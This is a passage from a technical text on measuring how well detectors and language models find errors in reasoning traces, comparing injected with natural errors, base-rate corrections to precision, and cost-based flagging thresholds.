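The positions of the flags also help show whether a detector reads the reasoning. A detector that only compares answers can detect that version D is wrong but can't locate the error, so few of its flags should land on step 3. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied the reference answer, the share of faulty traces with a flag placed after the first error rose from 0.21 to 0.35.

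A detector could also produce the first row's pattern by solving the problem and comparing each step with its own solution. To test for this, the evaluator can add correct solutions that use different steps, such as 48 − 25 = 23 and then 23 + 12 = 35. If the detector flags these more often than version A, it is penalising steps for being unfamiliar.

If the detector will be given reference answers when it is deployed, the evaluator should also run versions A and D with 41 as the reference. The traces stay the same, so any change in the flags comes from the reference.

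Another check is to have the detector solve each problem separately and split the results by whether it succeeds. A detector that just compares each solution's answer with its own will do well on the problems it can solve, but on the others it will flag many clean controls, because their correct answers differ from its own.

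## Testing a model that checks its own reasoning

Injected errors are a doubtful test for a model that checks its own reasoning, because the altered step is not what the model would have written. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "48 + 12 =", it may give 60 a probability of 0.999 and 66 almost none. If an evaluator changes 60 to 66, the model can flag 66 as improbable without checking the sum. When the model writes 66 itself, 66 was usually a fairly likely continuation, so this clue is weak or missing.

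Injected errors may also be easier to detect because evaluators usually put them into traces the model got right. The model can do the steps these errors alter, whereas its natural errors occur mostly on steps that are hard for it.

### Finding, noticing and repairing

Studies of "self-correction" often combine three tasks: finding an error in a finished trace, noticing it while still reasoning, and repairing it. Precision and recall mean something different for each:

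| Task | What counts as a flag | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model names a step as wrong when it rereads the finished trace | Share of wrong steps it names | Share of named steps that are wrong |
| Noticing | The model expresses doubt about a step before the trace ends | Share of wrong steps it doubts | Share of doubted steps that are wrong |
| Repairing | The model replaces a step | Share of wrong steps it replaces with correct ones | Share of replacements that turn a wrong step into a correct one |

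Suppose a model writes 100 steps, 10 of them wrong. It flags 12 steps as doubtful, including 6 of the wrong ones, so its recall for detecting errors is 0.60 and its precision is 0.50. It then replaces 8 of the flagged steps and fixes 4 errors, so its recall for repairing errors is 0.40 and its precision is 0.50. It repaired two thirds of the errors it flagged. Six of the original errors remain, including four it never flagged.

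Checking the final answer can't replace these counts, because a model may detect an error and fail to fix it. It may also reach the right answer without detecting the error, as the models tested by Phan and colleagues often did.

### Doubt after a correct step

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether reasoning models recover when someone edits their traces. They used nine open models and kept only problems that all nine could solve. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue eight times. Some edits added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Two were meant to be harmless and either added a correct step written by another model or paraphrased all the reasoning so far.

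The models usually still reached the right answer, though the smallest model did so less reliably and early edits did more damage. But their expressions of doubt weren't specific to errors. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. A classifier measured how that rate changed in the 20 sentences after each edit. Doubt rose most after wrong or irrelevant text, but it also rose somewhat after a correct step from another model. In one such case, the model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. An evaluator who counted doubt as error detection would have recorded a false alarm caused by unfamiliar text.

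Paraphrasing lowered the rate of doubt to 7.6%, even though the new wording also came from another model, so unfamiliar text doesn't always raise doubt. The paraphrases had removed most of the hedging, and the models continued in the same assured style. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, although the paraphrases were meant to keep the content unchanged. The way a trace is written can therefore change how often a model expresses doubt about it, whether or not it contains an error.

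Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested whether models could identify unhelpful thoughts and recover from the same thoughts when they appeared in their own reasoning. They used four kinds: rambling, irrelevant thoughts, thoughts that answer a slightly different question, and thoughts that lead to a wrong answer. When shown a question and a thought, models usually judged correctly whether the thought was helpful. When the researchers injected the same thoughts into the models' reasoning, performance dropped sharply, and the models often continued an irrelevant line of thought. Larger models recovered from short irrelevant thoughts less well than smaller ones, even when told to re-evaluate their reasoning.

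These results look less encouraging than those of von Recum and colleagues, who point out that the misleading text in the experiment on unhelpful thoughts came at the start, so the model had no reasoning of its own to return to. High scores for identifying unhelpful thoughts also call for some caution, because a model that solves the question can judge a thought by its answer. The prompt told models not to solve the question, but in early trials they tended to do so anyway.

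### The same error as the model's own and as the user's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error fixed and changed only who appeared to have made it. In one condition, the wrong text stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same text stood in the user's message, and the model replied to it. Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models, counting four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, on three sets:

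- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3.
- 1,313 solutions to grade-school problems, into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors.
- 448 solutions from PRM800K, with errors that a language model had made naturally.

A model succeeded if it ended with the right answer. These are the average shares of successes:

| Test set | Error shown as the user's | Error shown as the model's own | Model's own, with "Wait" appended |
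|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 0.910 | 0.499 | 0.957 |
| Grade-school problems | 0.881 | 0.183 | 0.796 |
| PRM800K | 0.620 | 0.200 | 0.504 |

Tsui calls the gap the "self-correction blind spot" and defines it as

1 − (success rate on the model's own errors) / (success rate on the user's errors)

On average, the models' success rate at correcting an error was 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be their own. This is a relative drop, not the share of errors they missed. Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, so the models could often correct these errors but didn't start to on their own. Reasoning models showed little or no gap, probably because their training data contain many examples of correcting mistakes.

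The models corrected some errors when they appeared in the user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they failed to correct those same errors in their own answers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. A user's message calls for a reply, and a reply to a wrong answer naturally begins by judging it, whereas a model can stop after its own wrong answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation.

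The role changes the model's internal state in a way that affects its success rate. Tsui represented this state as a list of numbers, calculated the average difference between the two conditions, and used it to shift the state towards the "user's error" condition. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the success rate on the model's "own" errors in grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

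Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the success rates show how often a model corrects an error but not how often it would abandon a correct answer. A word that makes models reconsider every answer would score well even if it also made them abandon correct ones.

The models also hadn't written any of these injected errors themselves, even those shown as their own. To test natural errors, Tsui took mistakes that three models had made in *ProcessBench* and showed each model its own mistakes as if the user had made them. For two of the models, the next table compares these results with those on injected errors that were also shown as the user's. The last column covers only GSM8K and MATH, leaving out the two hardest subsets of *ProcessBench*.

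| Model | Injected errors, grade-school problems | Own natural errors | Own natural errors, easier subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 9.9% | 12.4% |

The samples in the last column are small (64 and 105 errors), and MATH problems are harder than grade-school ones, but those two things alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Models make most of their errors on problems they can't reliably solve. Tsui also notes that the natural errors were by definition ones the model had left uncorrected the first time. Models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of natural errors across this source and a second one. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors a model has the knowledge to catch, and warns that the 64.5% gap is a property of the experiment, not an estimate of how often models fail in use.

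### Critiquing finished traces

DeltaBench, which supplied the traces for the ReasonDiag study, tests whether detectors can find naturally occurring errors in finished traces. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They divided each trace into sections, about 16 on average, and had graduates in the relevant subjects mark the faulty ones. Each detector then listed the sections it classified as wrong, and its score was its F1 averaged across traces.

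The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a recall of 0.57, a precision of 0.37 and an average F1 of 0.41. All three source models scored lower on their own traces than on those of the other models:

| Model as critic | F1 on other models' traces | F1 on its own traces | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.22 | 0.17 | 23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |

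He and colleagues conclude that models are worse at self-critique. They may be right, but each row compares different traces, so DeepSeek-R1's errors may just be harder to find. Only 3.1% of its errors were miscalculations, compared with 17.9% for QwQ, and miscalculations were the easiest kind of error for most detectors to find. The density of errors may also differ, which would change F1 even for a critic that flags at random.

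This explanation fits QwQ less well. QwQ makes many of the easy errors, which should help it when it reads its own traces, yet it still did worse on them. An evaluator can separate the effect of authorship from that of error difficulty by having an unrelated critic read both sets of traces. If that critic also scores 36% lower on DeepSeek-R1's traces, authorship doesn't explain the gap. If it scores the same on both sets, DeepSeek-R1 has particular difficulty with its own errors.

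The annotators also marked places where a model paused to reflect on its work. In 67.8% of the sampled traces, they found no reflection that helped lead to the right answer. He and colleagues had selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so this figure overstates how often reflection fails in general. Even so, phrases such as "let me check" are poor evidence that a model has noticed anything.

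### Stated confidence at the moment of error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models notice natural errors in their reasoning. Four open models without reasoning training solved mathematics problems. After each step, they rated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far, from 0 to 100%. If a model notices an error, its confidence should drop.

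Theron started with 15,200 traces and kept only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the problems weren't beyond its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step in each trace, without seeing the confidence figures, and found errors in 2,017 traces. On a sample of *ProcessBench* traces, it had identified the exact first wrong step in 85% of faulty solutions and accepted 97% of correct ones.

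At the first wrong step, average confidence in the solution was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. If a drop of at least 10 points counts as a flag, the results are:

| Model | Wrong steps flagged (recall) | Matched correct steps flagged (false-positive rate) | AUC at equal step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.53 |
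| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.50 |

The last column compares only steps with the same step number, because every step from the first error onwards counts as off track. Without that restriction, a rule that ignores the text and rates later steps as more likely to be off track has an AUC of 0.69 to 0.74, well above any AUC obtained from the models' stated confidence.

Theron then tested repair. A program cut traces after the first wrong step and replaced the model's stated confidence with either 95% or 10%. It did the same to correct traces as clean controls. In one version of the test, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its steps if its rating for the solution so far was below 50%. The results for that version are:

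| Model | Right answer after a wrong step, 95% stated | Right answer after a wrong step, 10% stated | Reconsiders after a wrong step, 10% stated | Reconsiders after a correct step, 10% stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 38.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

Low stated confidence helped all four models fix some of the errors they hadn't reported. But the last two columns are nearly equal. The models went back because the stated confidence was low, whether or not the step was wrong, and they lost some correct answers as a result. Without the clean controls, Llama's 92.3% would look like excellent recall.

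Theron concludes that the models fail to detect their own errors as they write. The results for stated confidence support this, but the models' wording may be more informative. Even when the program stated a confidence of 95%, Llama used phrases such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 49.1% of continuations from wrong steps. No model did so in more than 4.5% of continuations from correct steps. Llama may have detected many errors only later, for instance when the numbers stopped making sense. Late detection still counts, so an evaluator should record both the doubt and how many steps after the error it appeared.

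The study didn't give the models their own traces to check in a separate conversation, so it can't show whether they would have found the same errors on rereading. All four models are also small, and the findings may not hold for larger ones or for reasoning models.

### Training on realistic injected errors

Training a model on realistic injected errors can still fail to elicit self-correction. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reports this failure for multiplication, where the injection program generated nearly all of the models' natural errors.

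The researchers trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. One fifth of the training traces contained one to four injected errors. The researchers followed each error with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models learned to produce the sentence and the correction, but the training didn't reward them for writing the error.

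To test the models, the researchers cut traces immediately after the first error and had the models continue them. They counted an error as recognised if the model's next step was the sentence about a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from a copy of each model trained only on correct traces.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
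|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen also often failed to correct errors that it had recognised. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the injected ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original error. Overall accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for Gemma.

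The list of injected errors matched the list of natural ones, but natural errors also depend on where they occur. The program chose positions at random, so most injected errors fell on steps the model would have got right. The model could learn to output "I made a mistake" whenever a number differed from the one it predicted. On a natural error, the wrong number is often the one it predicts, which would also explain why it repeated the error. The researchers likewise blame a mismatch between the injected errors and the context-dependent errors models make, though they leave the exact mechanism open.

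A self-monitor's recall on injected errors can therefore be far above its recall on its own errors, even if the two kinds look the same in the text. So an evaluator can't validate an injected set just by showing that it covers the natural errors.

Injected errors can still be useful. These models had trained on them, which probably widened the gap, and a detector without that training might show a smaller one. A separate detector is also less likely to share the expectations of the model that wrote the trace. And if a self-monitor misses even injected errors, there is little reason to expect it to catch the subtler ones it makes itself. The study didn't count how often the models corrected steps that were already right, so its recognition rates measure recall but not precision.

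### A design with natural errors and matched controls

A better test compares natural errors, injected errors and correct steps from the same model on the same problems:

1. Have the model solve each problem many times, and keep the problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.
2. Label the first wrong step in a random sample of the traces, including those with right answers. If the evaluator labels only traces that end in a wrong answer, the errors that the model noticed and repaired drop out, and its recall looks too low. A slip that the model later repairs must count as an error here, or noticing it would count as a false alarm.
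3. Cut each faulty trace directly after its first wrong step. This is the natural set.
4. For each natural error, take a correct trace of the same problem by the same model, and inject an error of the same type at about the same position. If the wrong step from the faulty trace fits, use that, so that the error itself is identical and only its context differs.
5. Cut another correct trace at the same position and leave it unedited, as the clean control.
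6. Make a second control by replacing the last step of a correct trace with an equally correct step written by another model. Doubt about this step measures the reaction to foreign text.
7. Have the model continue from every cut trace, with the same prompt and settings as before, and record whether it doubts the last step within a fixed distance, such as the next three steps.

Suppose there are 200 traces of each kind, with these results:

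| Last step before the cut | Traces doubted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 40 | 0.20 |
| Injected error | 150 | 0.75 |
| Correct, unedited | 10 | 0.05 |
| Correct, written by another model | 70 | 0.35 |

An evaluator who used only the injected errors and the unedited controls would report a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 150/160 = 0.94. On natural errors, recall is 0.20 and precision is 40/50 = 0.80. Part of the difference arises because the model flags 35% of correct steps when another model wrote them (last row). With those steps as the control, recall minus false-positive rate on injected errors falls from 0.70 to 0.40. This is still higher than the 0.15 for natural errors, probably because the injected errors are easier to detect.

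With open models, the evaluator can also measure the probability that the model assigned to the last step of each cut trace. If the model expresses doubt more often after improbable steps, even when they are correct, it is responding to low probability. Users of many commercial models can't supply the start of a reply, so the evaluator can't make these models continue from a cut trace. The evaluator can still look for doubt after natural errors in their complete traces, but can't run the injected comparison in the same way.

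The evaluator can use the same traces to test the other two tasks, finding and repairing errors. To test finding, the evaluator shows the model the whole trace in a new conversation, without saying who wrote it, and asks which steps are wrong. To test repairing, the evaluator names the wrong step and asks the model to redo it. If the model finds 60% of its natural errors on rereading but detects only 20% while reasoning, a separate review is worthwhile. If it also finds only 20% on rereading, but can repair most errors once someone points them out, it needs a different detector.

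## Carrying the result over to natural errors and choosing a threshold

A detector's precision on a test set applies elsewhere only if errors are equally common there, and test sets usually contain more errors than ordinary reasoning does. Evaluators can correct for this if they know the detector's recall R and false-positive rate F. The correction assumes that R and F stay the same on new traces, which a test on injected errors can't guarantee.

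### Precision at the base rate met in use

To make the correction, the evaluator puts the new base rate into the precision formula, P = πR / (πR + (1−π)F). For a detector with R = 0.90 and F = 0.20, the results per 1,000 steps are:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (half of the steps altered) | 450 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 0.157 (PRMBench) | 141 | 169 | 0.46 |
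| 0.02 (traces with few errors) | 18 | 196 | 0.08 |

To keep a precision of 0.82 at a base rate of 2%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of 0.004, one fiftieth of its current rate.

If the detector reports a probability of error for each step, those probabilities need the same correction. Suppose they are accurate on a test set in which half of the steps are wrong. A step with a 0.90 probability of error has odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 2%, the evaluator multiplies those odds by 0.02/0.98, which gives 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 0.16.

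The base rate in use is usually unknown, but the flag rate q is easy to observe. Since q = πR + (1−π)F, it follows that

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts to evaluations judged by a language model. If the detector in the table flags 21.4% of steps when in use, the estimate is 0.014/0.70 = 0.02.

The base-rate estimate is unreliable when errors are rare. If the evaluator measured F on 1,000 correct steps, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.175 to 0.225, even if the steps are independent. The base rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 5%, and precision could be anywhere from near zero to 0.23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites an older result that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/(R − F)². When a detector is weak, R is close to F, so its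 flag rate gives almost no information about how common errors are.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes how the correction fails in practice for a language model that checks the conversations of transaction agents. The model's recall was only about 0.2, so when it flagged nothing on one set, that was no evidence that the set was free of defects. If it had flagged 10% of turns with no false alarms, the true share of faulty turns would have been about 50%. That figure is only an illustration, because R, F and q must all use the same unit, and the recall of 0.2 was measured over patterns of failure, not turns.

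These problems don't arise if people judge a random sample of the flags raised in use, because this measures precision without any assumption about R or F.

### Why recall and the false-positive rate change

Recall is an average over kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of wrong sums and 50% of missing conditions. On a test set where 90% of the errors are wrong sums and the rest are missing conditions, its recall is 0.905. If only 20% of the errors in actual use are wrong sums, its recall falls to 0.59, even though it still catches the same share of each kind.

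If an evaluator reports recall for each kind of error, others can recalculate the average for their own mix. But this doesn't help with kinds of error missing from the test set, a gap that was part of Pandit and colleagues' objection to injected errors. Even within one kind, natural errors may be harder to detect than injected ones, as they were for the self-monitors trained on multiplication.

F depends on the correct steps, so it can change even if the errors don't. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. It counts correct answers as positive and reports an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science. If wrong answers are the positive class instead, F rises from 0.07–0.14 in mathematics to 0.42–0.65 on general science. Most of the false alarms come from harmless differences in language,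 formatting or notation, which would be less common in a test set limited to mathematics.

The text that a detector has already read can also shift its threshold. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) compared language models checking solutions with and without earlier rounds of checking and repair in their context. With one model and prompt, the earlier rounds lowered the false-positive rate by 6.47 percentage points. Recall fell by only 0.3 to 1.6 points in the reported comparisons. A detector tested in fresh conversations may therefore have a different F in the middle of a long session.

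Some evaluators state the assumption openly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures a classifier's error rates on a small labelled set, then uses them to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments. The labelled set contained no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the paper assumes that the error rates also hold for those pairs, and calls this "plausible but untested".

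### A test on real peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether results on injected errors carry over to natural ones. To study how to detect claims in peer reviews that the reviewed paper doesn't support, they had a language model insert such claims into reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences. They then fine-tuned detectors on the edited ICLR 2024 reviews. They discarded edits that kept the original meaning, but a change in meaning doesn't guarantee that the new claim is false.

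For the real test, two experts compared 1,161 unedited NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's flags. They found 20 reviews with an unsupported claim, a base rate of 1.7%. The unit here is the whole review, so a flag doesn't show which sentence is wrong. Precision in the last column follows from the counts:

| Detector | Faulty reviews found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | False-positive rate | Precision |
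|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 23.1% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 29.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning on injected errors helped the larger detector with real ones, mainly by reducing false alarms. It found all 20 faulty reviews, but the same model without fine-tuning found 19, and GPT-OSS-120B found all 20 without any such training. With only 20 faulty reviews, a recall of 1.00 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 1.00.

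The same detector had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.85 on equal numbers of edited and unedited NeurIPS reviews. These values imply an F of about 0.13. Correcting for the base rate alone predicts a precision of 0.10 on the real reviews, but the measured precision was 0.07. The lower rate of errors therefore explains most of the fall from 0.87, and the rise in F to 0.22 explains the rest.

Lin and colleagues inspected 200 flags from a larger set of 13,803 reviews and confirmed only 11. Some false alarms occurred because the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer. The injection procedure kept only original reviews that agreed with the summary review written for each paper, which may have made those reviews look too easy. Some of the 252 false alarms could also be errors that the experts overlooked.

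F can fall as well as rise. GPT-OSS-120B's benchmark scores imply that it flagged about 80% of unedited NeurIPS reviews, but it flagged 33% of the real set, which came from the same conference and year. The choice of reviews or details of the setup must have caused this difference.

### When a ranking carries over

An evaluator who only wants to choose between detectors needs their ranking to stay the same on natural errors, even if their scores change. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) provide some evidence from a related task. In their benchmark, an AI agent sees a symptom in a data system, such as a wrong revenue figure, and has to name the component that caused it. They injected most of the faults, but also collected real incidents from public code repositories, keeping those where the old code reproduced the symptom and the corrected code removed it.

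Their first comparison used 10 real incidents and three older OpenAI models. GPT-5 did best on both kinds of fault, then GPT-5 mini, then GPT-4o mini. They then collected 40 real incidents and tested three newer models:

| Model | Correct causes, injected faults | Correct causes, real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.688 | 0.974 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.414 | 0.050 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.195 | 0.000 |

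The models again ranked in the same order, but their scores moved in opposite directions. DeepSeek V4 Flash explained 41% of the injected errors but only 2 of the 40 real incidents, while GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose. No single correction factor could have predicted both changes.

In the first comparison, the injected and real faults had no fault family in common. Nearly all the real incidents were logic mistakes that raised no error message, while the injected faults included duplicate keys and renamed columns. The three models ranked in the same order on both, which is encouraging given this difference. But three models will rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and these models were far apart in ability, which makes a matching order more likely.

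Detectors with similar scores on injected errors can switch order on natural ones. On the injected NeurIPS errors, the smaller fine-tuned detector in *HalluPeer* had a slightly higher F1 than the larger one, 0.88 against 0.86. On the real reviews, the smaller detector found four fewer errors and raised more false alarms, although 20 faulty reviews are too few to settle which detector is better.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports a larger reversal. It compares a trained detector, which reads a model's internal states, with the probability the model assigns to a text. The probability did better than the detector on FACTOR, where the false options differ from the true one by a small factual edit, but 18 points worse on reasoning errors. As with self-monitors, the model tended to assign low probability to the edits but not to the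 reasoning errors. An evaluator who compared the two methods only on edited facts would have chosen the wrong one for reasoning.

A sensible approach is to eliminate weak detectors using injected errors and save the labelling budget for testing the rest on natural errors. Measuring a recall of 0.80 to within 0.10 takes about 60 wrong steps, if the steps are independent. At a base rate of 2%, finding that many takes a random sample of about 3,000 steps, which is why injected errors remain attractive.

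### Setting the threshold from costs

Once the evaluator has estimates for natural errors, the threshold should depend on what mistakes cost. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, each compared with the right decision about the same step. If a step has a probability s of being wrong, flagging it costs (1−s)c_FP on average and leaving it unflagged costs s × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

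s > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose a person takes 2 minutes to read each flagged step, and an unflagged error takes 40 minutes to trace later. A false alarm wastes 2 minutes. Catching an error also takes 2 minutes of reading, so missing one adds 38 minutes. The threshold is 2/(2 + 38) = 0.05, so the detector should flag any step with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

The next table applies this to the earlier example with 1,000 steps, 150 of them wrong, and scores whose means lie 1.5 standard deviations apart:

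| Setting | Flags | Errors missed | Minutes reading flags | Minutes tracing misses | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 150 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Threshold with the best F1 | 179 | 60 | 358 | 2,400 | 2,758 |
| Threshold from costs | 585 | 9 | 1,170 | 360 | 1,530 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The cheapest setting has a precision of only 0.24, and tuning for F1 costs more than having someone read every step. In ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues argue for prioritizing recall because of costs like these. Their argument would fail if a miss cost only as much as a few false alarms.

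If the base rate falls to 2%, the threshold stays at a 5% chance of error, but a step needs a higher suspicion score to reach it. If the evaluator raises the score threshold to match, the detector flags about 93 steps and the total time is about 550 minutes. With the old score threshold, the detector flags about 530 steps and the total time doubles to about 1,110 minutes.

Detectors that output only yes or no can't apply such a threshold, but an evaluator can still compare their total losses, c_FP × FP + c_FN × FN. In *HalluPeer*, Claude Opus 4.7 missed three faulty reviews and raised three false alarms, while the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B missed none and raised 252. Qwen3-32B is the better choice only if missing a faulty review is more than 83 times as harmful as a false alarm. That might be true if one false claim in a review could get a paper rejected, but many conferences couldn't assign enough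 people to check the flagged reviews.

The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of data and report the result on another. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) took a majority vote over several attempts at a planning task and let a verifier overrule it. The verifier corrected 90 wrong decisions but overturned 175 right ones. Letting it overrule only close votes seemed to turn this loss into a small gain, but the researchers had picked the cutoff on the evaluation set. When they chose it with each run held out in turn, the gain disappeared.

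### When a flag triggers a rewrite

If a model automatically rewrites every flagged answer, catching more errors may not raise accuracy, as the consistency check on formation energies showed. As before, let a be the share of flagged wrong answers that the rewrite corrects and b the share of flagged correct answers that it spoils. Rewriting an answer with a probability s of being wrong changes the expected number of correct answers by sa − (1−s)b. If a spoiled answer is as bad as an uncorrected one, rewriting helps only when

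s > b / (a + b)

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 correct, for a precision of 0.88. A second attempt corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the correct ones (74.6%), a net gain of 8 correct answers. At these rates, retrying flagged answers breaks even at a precision of 0.746/(0.746 + 0.123) = 0.86, so even the detector's high precision was barely enough.

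If the detector had flagged the same number of answers with a precision of 0.80, and a and b had stayed the same, rewriting would have lost about 27 correct answers. The average flag in the study was slightly above the break-even point, so the least certain flags may well have been below it. In that case, a stricter threshold could have gained more than 8 answers, even while catching fewer errors.

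Reducing the damage from a rewrite lowers the break-even point. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) had a model recompute only the flagged step, leaving the rest of the chain unchanged. This corrected at most 11.8% of the errors but carried little risk to correct steps. If recomputing spoiled 1% of correct steps, the break-even point would be 0.08, and even a detector with many false alarms would be useful.

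*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) builds the same calculation into a system that answers questions about financial documents. Trial runs give a recovery rate and a damage rate for each kind of repair. If the system detects a possible omission, it may only add text, and if it detects a possible wrong number, it may only replace the passage concerned. It chooses the repair with the largest expected gain and keeps the draft if no repair is expected to help.

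Even a perfect detector, with R = 1 and F = 0, raises accuracy by at most πa. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that, for the agents studied, interrupting runs would gain at most 4 to 8 percentage points even if a critic predicted every failure correctly.

Evaluators should measure a and b against independent labels, because the absence of further flags doesn't show that a rewrite worked. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that rewrote medical answers until its verifier stopped refuting any claim. In 15 of 160 audited cases, the verifier wrongly refuted a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an error. In 11 others, the system weakened a medically defensible claim until the verifier stopped refuting it, which is safer than introducing an error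 but makes the answer less useful.

### F-beta, and a case for precision

When costs are too uncertain for a threshold, evaluators sometimes use the F-beta score, which generalises F1:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1. A larger β gives more weight to recall and a smaller one gives more weight to precision. In the example with 1,000 steps, the choice of β decides which threshold looks better:

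| Setting | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold of 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Score threshold of 0 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Flag everything | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

A large β also raises the score of a detector that flags every step. When half of the steps are wrong, such a detector has an F2 of 0.83, so any report of an F2 score should include this baseline.

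The denominator of F-beta is (1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP, so F2 weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. But maximising F2 doesn't give the threshold that minimises cost at that ratio. F-beta is highest when the detector flags steps whose probability of being wrong is at least F_β/(1 + β²), where F_β is the best score. In the example, the best F2 is 0.64, so the threshold is 13%. The cost rule, with c_FN four times c_FP, gives 20%. F-beta is a reasonable way to state a preference when comparing detectors, but if the costs can be estimated, it is better to set the threshold from them directly.

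In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had a clear reason to prefer precision. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents that operate phones can recover from a mistake. Each test restores the phone to its state around the first error in an earlier run, and a new agent continues from there. The errors are natural, and people labelled 80 of the cases. To add 312 more, the researchers used Gemini Flash 3.0 as both a detector, which flagged suspected wrong steps from screenshots, and a verifier, which then rechecked each flagged step against the resulting screen.

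When measured against human labels, the second check raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8% and lowered recall from 51.6% to 50.8%. For every 1,000 wrong steps, it removed about 24 of the 76 false alarms and lost 8 correct flags. F1 barely changed, from 0.649 to 0.652, but F0.5 rose from 0.77 to 0.78.

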